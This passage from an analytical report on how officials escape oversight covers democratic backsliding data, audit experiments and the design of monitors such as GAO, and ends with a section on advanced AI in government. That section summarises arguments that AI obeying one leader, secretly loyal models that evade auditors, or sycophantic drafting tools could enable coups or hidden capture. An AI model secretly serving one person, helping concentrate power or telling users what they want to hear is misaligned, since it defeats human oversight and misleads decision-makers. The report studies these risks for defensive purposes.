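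Prosecutors can charge officials who break the law, but the results varied widely. Peru imprisoned both Montesinos and the president he served, while only one person went to prison over Iran-Contra. Stalin and Orbán could change most of the rules that limited them, so courts had little to punish. Some of Trump's dismissals broke a statute, and others now look lawful.

The most important difference is probably whether an official deceives a superior or a superior removes overseers. Zhao Gao deceived his superior, and a superior in that position needs to be able to dismiss people quickly. Orbán and Trump were superiors who replaced the people watching them, and in cases like theirs easy dismissal weakens oversight. The same rule on dismissal can therefore protect oversight in one government and harm it in another. Hoover belongs partly in both groups, because he misled attorneys general while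 doing favours for presidents.

Voters played no part in the Chinese or Soviet cases. Americans re-elected Reagan before they knew about Iran-Contra, and Peruvians re-elected Fujimori in 1995 without knowing what Montesinos was doing. Hungary is the only case in which voters repeatedly re-elected a government whose changes to the courts and constitution were already public, so their votes are much better evidence of consent than Fujimori's victory was.

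### What seven successes cannot show

All seven cases involve people who gained power, so we can learn very little from them about how often someone in a similar post does so. Suppose a thousand officials control what their superiors read, and ten of them abuse that control to gain power. All ten cases would involve control of documents, yet the risk from any one such official would be 1 percent.

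Comparing the seven cases with similar offices where no one accumulated power would help show which features are dangerous. The Soviet party's earlier secretaries kept the same kinds of files as Stalin without becoming powerful, so the files alone cannot explain his rise. But some offices may have stayed uneventful only because no ambitious person held them. Van Lit (2026), in *Autocratic Counterfactuals*, compares untested democracies to a driver without a seatbelt who has never had an accident, and a ministry could likewise lack safeguards without having had trouble yet.

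The evidence on failed attempts is better for elected leaders. Haggard and Robert Kaufman based their theory on sixteen countries where democracy had declined. They pointed to polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and incremental steps. In fourteen of the sixteen, the ruling party and its allies controlled the legislature. But leaders who tried and failed to concentrate power might have controlled their legislatures too, and a study of declines alone could not rule that out.

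*Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) fills part of this gap by comparing 22 countries where democracy declined with 13 where leaders whose commitment to constitutional limits was doubtful won office but did not subvert the system. The governing party held a majority of seats at some point in 20 of the 22, but in only 3 of the 13. In Colombia, Álvaro Uribe's support in the legislature peaked at about 40 percent, and he had to abandon his attempt at a third term. The Czech parliament voted down a government plan to abolish the Senate and adopt an electoral system that would have favoured the prime minister, Andrej Babiš.

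Ecuador appears in both groups. Lucio Gutiérrez, who lacked a majority, tried to impose compliant judges in the early 2000s, and opposition legislators forced him out. Rafael Correa's party later won up to 73 percent of the seats, and the high court's independence score fell from 1.96 to 0.59 on a four-point scale.

Kaufman's comparison has weaknesses. Some of the leaders in his group of 13 hardly tried to concentrate power. He thinks Néstor and Cristina Kirchner of Argentina avoided attacking the constitution because they had no majority. The public may also tolerate more from a leader popular enough to win most of the seats, whatever the legislature does.

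Van Lit uses a stricter method and gets a different result. The study matches 50 declines under elected leaders with countries that did not decline and had similar institutions except for one, and repeats this comparison for 21 factors. No single formal institution had a detectable effect on whether a decline began, but lower ideological polarization made one less likely.

Kaufman, by contrast, found that polarization was nearly as severe in most of the Eastern European countries that resisted as in Hungary and Poland. Both findings could be right if polarization mainly helps such leaders win office, and their share of the seats then determines how far they get. Neither study tests that explanation. Courts may still help despite Van Lit's result, since several institutions may work only in combination.

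These studies cover national governments led by elected politicians, so they apply mainly to Hungary, the United States and, less directly, Peru. What Hoover did with his files would barely change a country's democracy score.

### How often democracies decline

Most of this research uses data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that combines the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its indices run from 0 to 1, and it identifies an episode of decline when a country's electoral democracy score drops by at least 0.10 in total.

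*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries in decline and 18 improving at the end of 2025. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are no longer democracies. Hungary's score on the broader liberal democracy index fell by 0.451 after 2009, the largest drop among countries whose decline did not follow a recent democratic opening. The United States ranks fourth in that group, having lost 0.218 since 2023. Its elections scored about as well as before, but its score for Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025 alone.

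Sources disagree about the order in which institutions weaken. *How Autocratization Unfolds*, a study of 31 indicators across 63 declines in democracy, finds that checks between branches of government generally weaken first, then the media and civil society, and finally elections. A 2025 V-Dem policy brief says that governments typically attack the media and civil society first. If elections do weaken last, leaders who have disabled their monitors can often still lose an election, as Orbán did.

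According to the brief, 54 percent of democracies have had no decline since 1994. But where a decline did start, democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 episodes whose outcome is known, and about half of those countries later recovered. *How democracies prevail* (2021) also finds that democracies have become less able to avoid decline since the end of the Cold War.

### How often they recover

Summarizing the research on recovery, Scheppele writes that nearly 70 percent of 102 attempts to reverse a decline produced democracies, but that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered in the last thirty years declined again within five years. The findings in the original papers are more complicated.

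*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study behind her first figure, found 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022, of which only 50 ended in democracy. Many of the others returned an authoritarian country to the milder authoritarianism it had before. Adding four cases could not raise the share ending in democracy to 70 percent unless the researchers also reclassified many of the old ones.

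The paper contains two other figures close to 70 percent. In 68 of the 98 turnarounds, the country returned to roughly its previous level, whatever that level was. Of the 46 declines that had finished since the mid-1990s, 32 were reversed.

The second of these is probably too high. It leaves out 40 declines that were still going on in 2022, and if none of them turned around, the share would be 32 out of 86, or 37 percent. The rules also favour recoveries, because a decline counts as finished as soon as the score rebounds strongly, but if the score stays at the bottom, the decline counts as finished only after five years without a noticeable change.

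The 90 percent figure comes from *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025), which identifies 21 returns to democracy since 1994, five of them too recent to judge. Of the other 16, only Mali and Malawi kept their level of democracy for five years, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth. The remaining 14 failures are 88 percent of the 16 cases, although the paper's own percentages imply a slightly different total.

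Bianchi and colleagues count a recovery as failed if the score drops by more than 0.05 within five years. This is half the drop that V-Dem requires for an episode of decline, so some of the failures may have been fairly mild. The paper gives good reason to think that recent recoveries are fragile, but it does not show that nine out of ten countries went back to authoritarian rule.

Kaufman's figures support this. He lists twelve countries where a leader who had weakened democracy left office, and by 2024 only four had regained their earlier score. Poland's score fell from 0.82 to 0.44 under Law and Justice and had recovered to 0.62 by 2024.

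Hungary faces a harder recovery than most. V-Dem's brief finds that no democracy has returned to its previous level after a decline lasting more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Orbán governed for sixteen years. Bianchi and colleagues warn that new governments often keep the extra powers they inherit. Tisza has given up some of Fidesz's powers and used others, so it is too early to say whether Hungary will fit the pattern.

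### Sturdier than feared?

Some political scientists think this account is too gloomy. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao 2022) studied democracies between 1920 and 2019 and found that wealth strongly predicts survival, as long as it does not come from oil or minerals. It estimates that an average democracy with an income of $1,000 per person has just over a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years. At $10,000 the chance is 75 percent, and at $20,000 it is 97 percent.

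Brownlee and Miao also report that 22 of the countries that declined between 2000 and 2019, more than two-thirds of the total, did not break down. V-Dem reports in its brief that more than four-fifths broke down. They disagree partly about when a country stops being a democracy. Brownlee and Miao still called Hungary a democracy in 2022, while V-Dem has classed it since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections but falls short of democratic standards.

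Orbán's defeat shows that an electoral autocrat can lose an election, and V-Dem never claimed otherwise. Brownlee and Miao had found it easy to imagine ordinary ends to the careers of Orbán, Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro, Poland's Jarosław Kaczyński and India's Narendra Modi. Voters have since removed all of their governments except Modi's.

India shows how close some of these judgements are. One table in Kaufman's paper lists it among the countries that became authoritarian, while another lists it among those that stayed democratic. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies out of 179 countries in 2025, but they accept that the number could be from 74 to 95 because so many countries are near the dividing line.

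The size of the decline also depends on how countries are averaged. Nord and colleagues find that democracy has fallen back to its 1995 level if every country counts equally, and to its 1978 level if countries are weighted by population, largely because of India. They prefer weighting by population because it reflects how many people enjoy democratic rights. Counting countries equally is more useful for studying how often checks on power fail, since weighting by population would let one failure in India outweigh dozens elsewhere.

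In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) compared four datasets and found much smaller declines in democracy than the public debate implied. In two of them, the share of countries that were democracies was at or near a record, with one at 61 percent in 2018 and the other at 66 percent in 2019. In V-Dem's data, the share fell from 56 percent in 2010 to 52 percent in 2020, and it is 49 percent in the latest count.

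Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, also found that 54 countries got worse in 2025 and 35 improved, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House’s Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*. The United States had one of the largest drops among countries that Freedom House still rates as free.

Treisman estimated that the United States, given its wealth and long democratic history, had an extremely low risk of becoming authoritarian. V-Dem has since moved the country out of its top category, liberal democracy, for the first time in over fifty years, but still classed it as a democracy at the end of 2025. Treisman's forecast had therefore held up to that point. However, it covered only whether democracy would survive, and a president can dismiss most of his inspectors general without putting democracy's survival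 in doubt.

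## Which designs make oversight harder to escape

A rule that blocks one route to power usually leaves the others open. Protecting inspectors from dismissal would not have stopped North from using Swiss bank accounts, and auditing Hungary's books would not have stopped parliament from lengthening judges' terms. The table lists eight common designs and the routes each one mainly blocks.

| Design | Route it mainly blocks | Main cost |
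|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the person watched appoints and removes the monitor | Dismissal and patronage | Deadlock and long vacancies |
| Several monitors with separate sources of information | Bribery and control of documents | Duplicated work |
| Staggered terms | Replacing a whole board at once | A defeated government's choices stay on |
| A budget the executive cannot withhold | Starving a monitor of money | A lazy monitor still gets paid |
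| A duty to create and keep records | Secret files and proxies | Officials write less down |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Superiors who enforce silence | False complaints and leaks |
| Emergency powers that lapse unless renewed | Powers that outlast a crisis | A useful power may lapse too early |
| Review of the combined effect of many changes | Small lawful steps | Unelected reviewers can obstruct reform |

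Researchers have measured few of these effects, and most of the good measurements come from local government. At other levels of government, the evidence is mainly individual cases and reasoning about incentives.

### What audits achieve

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java, each of which was about to surface a dirt road with public money. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of being audited by the central government. The economist Benjamin Olken picked 283 of the villages at random and told them, before building started, that the auditors would certainly come. The auditors later read out their findings at open village meetings.

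Olken measured theft by comparing what each village reported spending with engineers' estimates of what its road had cost. The engineers based their estimates on samples dug from the finished roads, local prices and the wages villagers said they had received. On average, 24 percent of the money was missing. The certainty of an audit cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28 percent to just under 20.

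A fifth of the money disappeared even when officials knew that auditors were coming. Olken argues that this happened because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom anything that would prove a crime. Officials also adapted to the audits by giving more of the road jobs in the audited villages to their relatives.

Olken also randomly chose about two thirds of the 608 villages, regardless of whether they were certain to be audited, and sent out hundreds of invitations in each to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent. Less of the wage money went missing, but the invitations had no effect on losses from materials, which made up three quarters of the cost. Villagers know whether they received their own wages, but checking materials such as gravel takes work that mostly benefits other people.

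Brazil has used random audits on a much larger scale. From 2003 the federal comptroller's office drew municipalities in a public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two. The office also chose the projects to inspect at random, so neither the mayor nor the auditors could influence what was inspected. It published every report and sent copies to prosecutors, the federal police and the municipal legislature, so it was hard for any one recipient to suppress a report. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

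*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared Brazilian municipalities facing their first audit with others that the lottery had picked before. Corruption was 8 percent lower in places with an earlier audit, and legal action against officials there was 20 percent more likely. The published version (2018) gives the same figures. The 8 percent is a relative reduction, so it is smaller than Olken's eight percentage points, which were nearly 30 percent of what would otherwise have gone missing. Olken also measured the effect of threatening an audit that was certain to happen, while the Brazilian study measured the lasting effect of a past one.

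In the Brazilian study's model, 94 percent of the fall in corruption came from penalties other than losing elections, such as prosecution and damage to a mayor's reputation. Fear of losing elections contributed little, even though Ferraz and Finan had found in 2008 that voters used the audits to reward honest mayors and punish corrupt ones. The model predicts that making the non-electoral penalties 5 percent heavier would cut corruption by about 20 percent. Raising the chance of detection by five percentage points would cut it by 9 percent among first-term mayors and by only 1 percent among second-term mayors, who cannot run again. These are simulations, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the 8 percent.

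Predictable audits seem to reduce corruption less than unpredictable ones. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where audits published just before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. In Brazil, a lottery chose which towns to audit, so mayors could not tell when theirs would be picked.

### From mayors to presidents

In both countries the auditors came from a higher level of government. A village head in Java could not dismiss them or cut their budget, and a Brazilian mayor did not choose the federal prosecutor who read the report. A president or prime minister may be able to dismiss auditors, cut their budget and choose the prosecutor. Since the risk of legal action and a damaged reputation explains most of the Brazilian result, a leader with a friendly prosecutor could expect to escape much of the effect, as Orbán's circle did while Péter Polt was chief prosecutor.

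A second limit is that the studies measured stolen or wasted money. An official can capture a court without stealing anything, and an auditor would then find the accounts in order. Both limits suggest that routine audits would restrain a head of government less than they restrained these local officials, on whom the effect was moderate.

Two features of the studies should still be useful at higher levels of government. The lottery meant that nobody could choose whom to inspect, the decision that the Peruvian congressman sold to Montesinos. And Olken found the missing money by measuring the road, because the villages' own paperwork had to account for every rupiah and so could not be relied on to show what was missing. A national auditor who reads only an agency's files will, like Olken's government auditors, mostly find procedural faults. Bank records, suppliers' invoices or another agency's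 data let the auditor check those files against records that the agency did not write.

### Who appoints, dismisses and pays the monitor

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor since 1921, is the main American example of a monitor whose head the president cannot fire. Only Congress can remove the head, called the comptroller general, before the fifteen-year term ends, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution that gives a cause. The comptroller general also chooses who will act as head during a vacancy, as CREW's *The changing of GAO's guard* explains. Before Gene Dodaro retired in December 2025, he chose Orice Williams Brown, who had worked at GAO for more than thirty years. Trump therefore could not install a temporary head at GAO, although he had done so at several inspectors general's offices.

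Under Brown, GAO has continued to rule against the administration. In September 2026 it found that Trump had illegally cancelled $810 million in spending without Congress's approval (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

The rule on who can dismiss the comptroller general has so far protected GAO more than its place in the legislative branch has. The Library of Congress is also in the legislative branch, but the president appoints its head, and Trump dismissed her in 2025. Days later, his staff told the head of the copyright office, which is part of the library, that she was dismissed too. An appeals court let the copyright head stay while her lawsuit continued.

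But GAO's rulings have had little effect on the administration. The White House budget office argues that a legislative agency has no authority over the executive branch, and its director, Russell Vought, calls GAO "hyper partisan". The comptroller general may sue to release money that a president unlawfully withholds. Rosenberg (2026), in *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*, reports that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested nobody else may be able to sue, and that GAO has never taken the administration to court over these violations. Before Dodaro retired, one expert told Talking Points Memo that GAO "has done so very little in this area." Protection from dismissal made it safe for GAO to report violations but gave it no reason to risk losing in court.

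Officials can also weaken oversight by withholding its funding. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld the funds of the inspectors general's shared council, then released only a fraction of them, CREW reported in early 2026. Congress could prevent this simply by making such funds available automatically on the first day of the budget year.

The White House budget office does not control the release of Congress's own money, so it cannot hold back funding for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but Congress can cut that funding. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee backed a bill that would have cut GAO's budget by nearly half, to $415.4 million, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Wrap Up* (2025). House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Fiscal Year 2026 Legislative Branch Full Committee Markup Roll Call Votes* lists a section of the bill that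 would also have barred GAO from enforcing the law against withholding funds. GAO still had some 3,000 employees in November 2026, but the vote shows that a legislature led by the president's party may not want an effective auditor. Fixing GAO's budget for several years would help, but it would also keep funding a bad auditor for just as long.

The process for choosing the comptroller general has proved the easiest part of GAO's design to get around. A 1980 law creates a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties, which must recommend at least three people to the president. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) describes how Republicans skipped the commission in November 2026. On a Wednesday afternoon, staff of the Senate committee led by Rand Paul asked some Democratic offices for names by eight the next morning. Trump then nominated Eric Ueland,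 a senior official in the budget office that GAO had been investigating.

Paul replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months, and that under Obama each party had simply sent its own list. He is right about the lists, and the parties also failed to agree on one in the 1990s. But the commission that reported to Obama had worked for more than a year and interviewed about twenty candidates, and in 1998 Clinton picked David Walker, who was on both parties' lists and Clinton's own. The discussions could produce a candidate both parties accepted even without a joint list.

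There is also a case for Ueland. *'I'm not here as a plant.'* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026) reports that he spent years as a senior Senate aide and that, on the day of his hearing, he promised to oversee the administration he had worked for. But *GAO Watchdog* (Anderson, 2026) reports that more than twenty former inspectors general opposed him and that a Senate committee approved him by 8 votes to 7. Thom Tillis, the Republican who is holding up the nomination, suggested that Ueland might well have been confirmed if Republicans had used the normal process. A firmer law would bar the Senate from voting on anyone the commission had not listed.

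Some reformers would remove the president from the appointment process. R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* objects that current law gives the executive a role in one of Congress's main tools for overseeing it. House leaders were discussing bills on appointments to legislative agencies in March 2026, but they cancelled a committee vote to seek more agreement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Weigh Changing GAO, Librarian of Congress Appointments* (2026).

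### Moving inspectors general to Congress

The opinion article *Rebalancing Checks and Balances* proposes having Congress appoint inspectors general to fixed terms and placing them alongside GAO. It argues that their work is not inherently executive, because they can only recommend changes. The move would protect them against both kinds of attack made in 2025, since the president could neither dismiss them nor have the budget office withhold their money. It would also avoid most of the doubt that *Slaughter* has cast on removal protection inside the executive branch.

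The inspectors general would give up some powers in exchange. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to the comptroller general, because Congress can remove him. Inspectors general who make arrests or build criminal cases would probably have to stop.

They might also see less from outside the agencies they watch. GAO requests records from outside, and CREW quotes the budget office's top lawyer promising to cooperate only where GAO's work does "not unduly impede" the president's agenda. Moving them to Congress would make them harder to dismiss, but agencies could ignore them more easily.

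Moving all the inspectors general would also put them and GAO under the same congressional majority. If the president's party controls Congress, it could fill both with allies or cut both budgets in one bill. It would be safer to keep inspectors general where they are and send GAO a copy of every audit plan and finished report. GAO could then see which audits an inspector general had dropped, and a president who wanted to suppress an audit would have to deal with two institutions that he controls in different ways. This would duplicate some work. Either plan would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and reform is impossible while Trump is in office, according to the opinion article itself.

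### The loyalist left behind

If the Senate confirms Ueland this month, he could remain comptroller general until 2041. Every protection that kept Brown out of Trump's reach would then protect Ueland. If a new Congress thought he was shielding the administration, it could remove him only by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto, or by impeaching him and convicting him with two-thirds of the Senate.

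Changing the length or timing of terms does not remove this problem. Suppose an audit court has nine members on nine-year terms, with one leaving each year. A government elected for four years can choose four of them, one short of a majority. A government that stays for sixteen years chooses all nine, and its successor must then wait five years to replace a majority. Shorter terms would let the successor do this sooner, but they would also let the first government capture the court sooner by the same amount. Staggered terms therefore work well against a government that will probably lose the next election but poorly against one that keeps winning.

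An official's protection should depend on who chose him. Long terms on Hungary's Constitutional Court did little harm while candidates needed support from several parties, but they helped Fidesz entrench its power once it could fill the seats alone. Fazekas and colleagues wanted to end the terms of the constitutional judges whom a single party had chosen. A country could instead write this distinction into law in advance. Monitors with support from both government and opposition would get a long term and full protection, while those whom the majority chose alone would leave office with that majority.

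Such a rule works only if there is a real opposition. Montesinos bribed the ten legislators he needed for a majority and could presumably have bribed a few more to approve a judge. The rule also lets either side block an appointment. GAO had acting heads for more than two years before each of its last two permanent heads. This did little damage because the acting heads were career staff whom the president had not picked. A president who can name the acting head may prefer deadlock to agreeing on a permanent one.

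The danger of long, well-protected terms also depends on the office's powers. Such terms are much less dangerous in offices that collect and publish information, as audit offices and inspectors general mostly do, than in offices that can stop an elected government from acting. If a loyalist who can only investigate stays silent, another monitor can investigate instead, but nobody else can undo the veto of a loyalist on a budget council. Courts have to be able to stop a government, so for them the method of appointment matters most.

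A law can also let a court, or another body that the government of the day does not control, remove a prosecutor for neglecting the job. Neglect is hard to prove because a prosecutor can usually give a plausible reason for dropping any one case. Regular figures on complaints received, cases opened and cases dropped would at least let a court judge the pattern.

### Records and the people who report

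A duty to keep records works best when someone other than the official holds a copy. In November 1986 North and Poindexter deleted thousands of messages from the White House's internal email system, but investigators recovered many of them from backup tapes that neither man controlled. Montesinos kept the only copy of his contract with Channel 2, so if he had destroyed it, investigators would have had no other copy to recover.

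The duty must also cover private bodies that handle public money or do public work. Secord's companies kept the Enterprise's accounts, and the foundations that ran Hungarian universities were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A rule that covers only government offices gives officials a reason to act through private bodies instead. Under any such rule, officials who expect an auditor to read their notes will settle more matters by telephone. Requiring a signed order before certain acts, as American law now does for covert operations, limits this problem because subordinates can refuse to act without one.

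None of the seven cases came to light through an official channel for whistleblowers. Charles Allen of the CIA told his superiors about his suspicions over the Iranian money, but his report went no further. Montesinos's bookkeeper had to take a tape. A useful channel bypasses the chain of command, and Olken's village experiment provides some rare evidence for this. He gave villagers anonymous comment forms to return in sealed boxes, and each village produced hundreds of comments. On average, the forms made no measurable difference to how much money went missing. They reduced the losses in some cases, but only when schools handed them out. When village officials helped distribute the forms, a disproportionate share went to the officials' supporters.

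In the United States, the Office of Special Counsel protects federal employees who report wrongdoing. It has the same weakness as the inspectors general, because the president appoints its head, and Trump removed the incumbent in 2025. The Senate still had some influence over the replacement. Trump's nominee, Paul Ingrassia, withdrew that October because he did "not have enough Republican votes", according to Axios' *Trump nominee Ingrassia bows out amid GOP pushback* (2025). Government Executive reports that the administration also plans a government-wide nondisclosure agreement for federal employees, which a House bill would effectively block. Existing whistleblower laws might limit what such an agreement could forbid, but an employee who has signed one and cannot afford a lawyer may be unwilling to test those limits.

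Some complaints will be false or malicious, and some will expose real secrets. Sending complaints to a small, security-cleared staff outside the agency removes most of the risk to secrets. Sorting out the false and malicious complaints takes investigators' time, and an oversight body that is short of money will be tempted to cut back on that work.

### A legislature that can do its own work

Legislators need people to read what these monitors produce. Executive orders let US presidents make policy without passing a law, so presidents may have reason to issue more of them when the other party controls Congress. The political scientists Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower examined every non-ceremonial executive order issued between 1905 and 2013. According to their summary for LSE (2015), when the other party controlled Congress, presidents issued 55 percent more orders a year before 1945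 but 10 percent fewer after 1945.

In the mid-1940s Congress reorganised its committees and began hiring professional staff. Bolton and Thrower argue that a hostile Congress could restrain a president only once it had the means to write detailed laws and follow what agencies did. They find that the effect of divided government varies with the number of staff and the amount Congress spends on itself, which supports their explanation over others that only distinguish the years before the war from those after it. But the presidency also changed a great deal in 1945, and nobody can assign staff to Congress at random, so other causes are hard to rule out.

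The American states offer more variation. Barber and colleagues (2019) studied 24,232 orders by governors between 1993 and 2013 and found that hostile legislatures with the capacity to retaliate restrained governors. But other research on the states found that governors issue more orders when a strong legislature makes bargaining difficult. *Checks in the balance*, by Bolton and Thrower, defines capacity as a combination of resources and formal powers, and a legislature probably needs both. Extra staff would not have helped the Peruvian Congress after Montesinos bought its majority.

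Counting only executive orders can also mislead. *Divided Government Strategic Substitution and Presidential Unilateralism*, which covers 1946 to 2020, confirms that presidents issue fewer executive orders under divided government, but also finds that they become more likely to use memoranda and other less visible instruments. This may undo part of the restraint. Audits of road projects in Java led to a similar shift, with more of the jobs going to relatives. When Democrats take over Congress in January, their staff should count memoranda as well as executive orders.

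Giving a legislature its own expert staff costs money, and voters rarely like seeing politicians spend money on themselves. Such staff also do not help when the majority does not want to scrutinize the government. They are valuable when someone in the legislature has a reason to act, because expertise takes years to build and an opposition that has just won an election cannot hire it quickly.

### Powers that lapse and steps that add up

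In Howell and colleagues' model, courts keep approving more executive power because a refusal is permanent. Expiry dates make refusal less risky, because a legislature that lets a power lapse can grant it again. After the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 26 American states passed laws limiting executive power in emergencies, according to an opinion article at RealClearPolicy (2021).

Oversight is harder to escape when officials need the legislature's approval to keep a power than when the legislature has to vote to take it away. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed some for decades. Congress can vote to end one early, but the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when both chambers voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border. If each emergency ended after 30 days unless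 both chambers voted to extend it, Trump would have needed their support to continue his.

Even that rule depends on a legislature that is independent of the government. Hungary's parliament repeatedly extended the emergency that Orbán's government declared in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. Requiring each renewal to win a larger majority than the last would eventually give the opposition a say, but it could also end an emergency power during a real war.

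Escape from oversight is hardest to block when it happens through small lawful steps, and nobody has measured how well any design blocks it. The Venice Commission assessed Hungary's new constitution as a whole, but it could only advise. A national body with the same task could keep a public list of every change to a monitor's appointment, term, budget or powers. When a new bill touched any of these, the body would have to report how the bill would combine with the changes already listed. In Hungary, such a body might have noticed that a budget veto, a deadline and the president's power to dissolve parliament could together bring down a government.

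A delay is safer than giving such a body a veto, which would create the kind of office that is most dangerous in a loyalist's hands. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, and a country could apply the same rule to any law that weakens a monitor. A government that wanted to weaken a monitor would then not know who would be in office when the change took effect, and voters could object at the election.

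The rule would have to cover its own repeal, unlike the four-fifths rule that Fidesz abolished in 2010. It probably would not have stopped Fidesz, which won again in 2014, but the party would have had to win that election before its changes to the courts could take effect. If the rule applied to every change in a monitor's position, including repairs, Tisza would now have to wait until 2030 to undo what Fidesz did.

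## How advanced AI in government changes these checks

Every official in the seven cases needed help from many people. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600, and Hoover needed agents in eight cities just to open letters. Some helpers eventually refused, leaked or left. No official would follow Zhao Gao once he wore the imperial seal, Montesinos's bookkeeper took a tape, and Péter Magyar quit Orbán's party and then beat it in an election.

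Most helpers did what their superiors wanted, but a secret that depends on many people can easily get out even if nearly all of them are loyal. Suppose each person in a secret operation has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in any year. The chance that nobody exposes it that year is less than 1 percent with 500 people and about 95 percent with five. These odds are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another, but the operation would clearly be easier to keep secret if AI systems took over the work of the other 495.

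### Staff who cannot refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a group that researches the effects of AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this limit on rulers. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. A leader could then hand the work of soldiers and officials to AI that obeys only him, and would no longer have to win over people who might think an order illegal.

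Davidson and his colleagues expect resistance to such systems, since armies and governments would face pressure to make their AI follow the law. But a head of state already has the right to give many orders, so he can give a respectable reason for wanting AI to obey them. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a country that fears war buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which the robots should follow when the two conflict.

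A small group could also gain power without replacing anyone if it had exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. Presidents might demand such access on security grounds, and company executives might demand it to get more work done. The group would have better legal, political and technical advice than courts, legislators or rivals. Forethought also warns that someone could build an AI system that secretly serves one person, and that outside auditors might not detect this.

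Much of the study concerns sudden coups, but gradual capture would be easier. Governments seldom use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. A tax office that can examine one return in a hundred might, with AI, examine every return filed by the government's critics, and each audit would be lawful on its own. Today the employees who pick the targets of such a campaign can report it. With AI, fewer employees would be in a position to do so, which would matter most in bodies that restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions.

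The argument is strongest if AI replaces nearly everyone. If it replaces only some people, those who remain may gain leverage, because an operation that depends on five technicians stops if they refuse to work. However, a leader can choose and reward five people far more carefully than 500.

### How much of this exists in late 2026

In April 2025 Davidson and his colleagues wrote that these dangers depended on AI far more advanced than the systems of the time. Some of that gap has closed. As of December 2026, the best systems outperform leading experts on some problems in mathematics and cryptography, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their reliability still varies a lot from task to task, and no country has replaced most of its soldiers or civil servants with AI. The leading companies have stronger systems than the ones they sell. Exclusive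 access to the strongest systems is therefore a nearer danger than a government staffed by AI systems loyal to one person.

Governments already use AI widely for narrower work. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses in their inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). The inventory does not measure how much each use influences decisions. Caputo notes that agencies were adopting AI in the same two years in which the administration cut their expert staff and made career officials easier to dismiss.

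US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. In 2026 the US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Human decisions are a safeguard only if the people making them can find out what the software left out.

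### The person who signs

Niu thinks power can move without any change in who signs the decisions. He compares AI systems to China's imperial secretaries, and his argument concerns software that selects documents, summarises them and drafts replies.

In a common design, the software turns a question and a large collection of documents into lists of numbers, uses them to find the documents closest to the question, and passes only the top few to the language model. The official reads an answer based on those few and cannot see which documents the search left out. If the software rates an unusual legal argument as distant from the question, the official may never learn that the argument exists.

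AI drafts can also become decisions by default, as the Ming secretaries' slips did, because approving a draft takes far less work than checking it. An official who overrules the software and is wrong takes the blame alone, while one who follows it can blame the system. Niu adds that developers train many models on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with its user. A minister who asks whether a favourite plan will work may therefore get a list of reasons it will.

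Niu's main examples are two welfare scandals. The Dutch tax authority used software to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and the software treated dual nationality as one of the signs. Case officers could in theory review each file, but flagged families faced rigid debt collection. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. Neither scheme relied on AI that writes summaries and drafts. The Dutch scandal also had other causes, including the rigid enforcement and weak legal remedies that the Venice Commission criticised. The two cases are good evidence that officials defer to automated results, but weaker evidence of what newer systems will do.

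It is also unclear who gains the power that the signer loses. Unlike a palace eunuch, a formula for ranking documents has no ambitions, so effective power would pass to whoever sets the ranking, writes the system's standing instructions or chooses the supplier. This could be a minister's aide or a contractor. The official could also lose control without anyone gaining it. An overseer who wants to detect capture should therefore ask who can change those settings, just as a Bolshevik might have asked who ran the Secretariat's records department.

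### Fewer reported failures

Niu tested part of his argument with data on ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digital administration absorbs failures before the public hears of them, a country should have fewer publicly known AI failures as its public services move online. For each country and year, he checked whether any incident appeared in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of failures from the press and other public sources. He compared this with the country's previous-year score for online services in a United Nations index. He looked at changes within each country over time, so lasting differences between countries do not affect the result.

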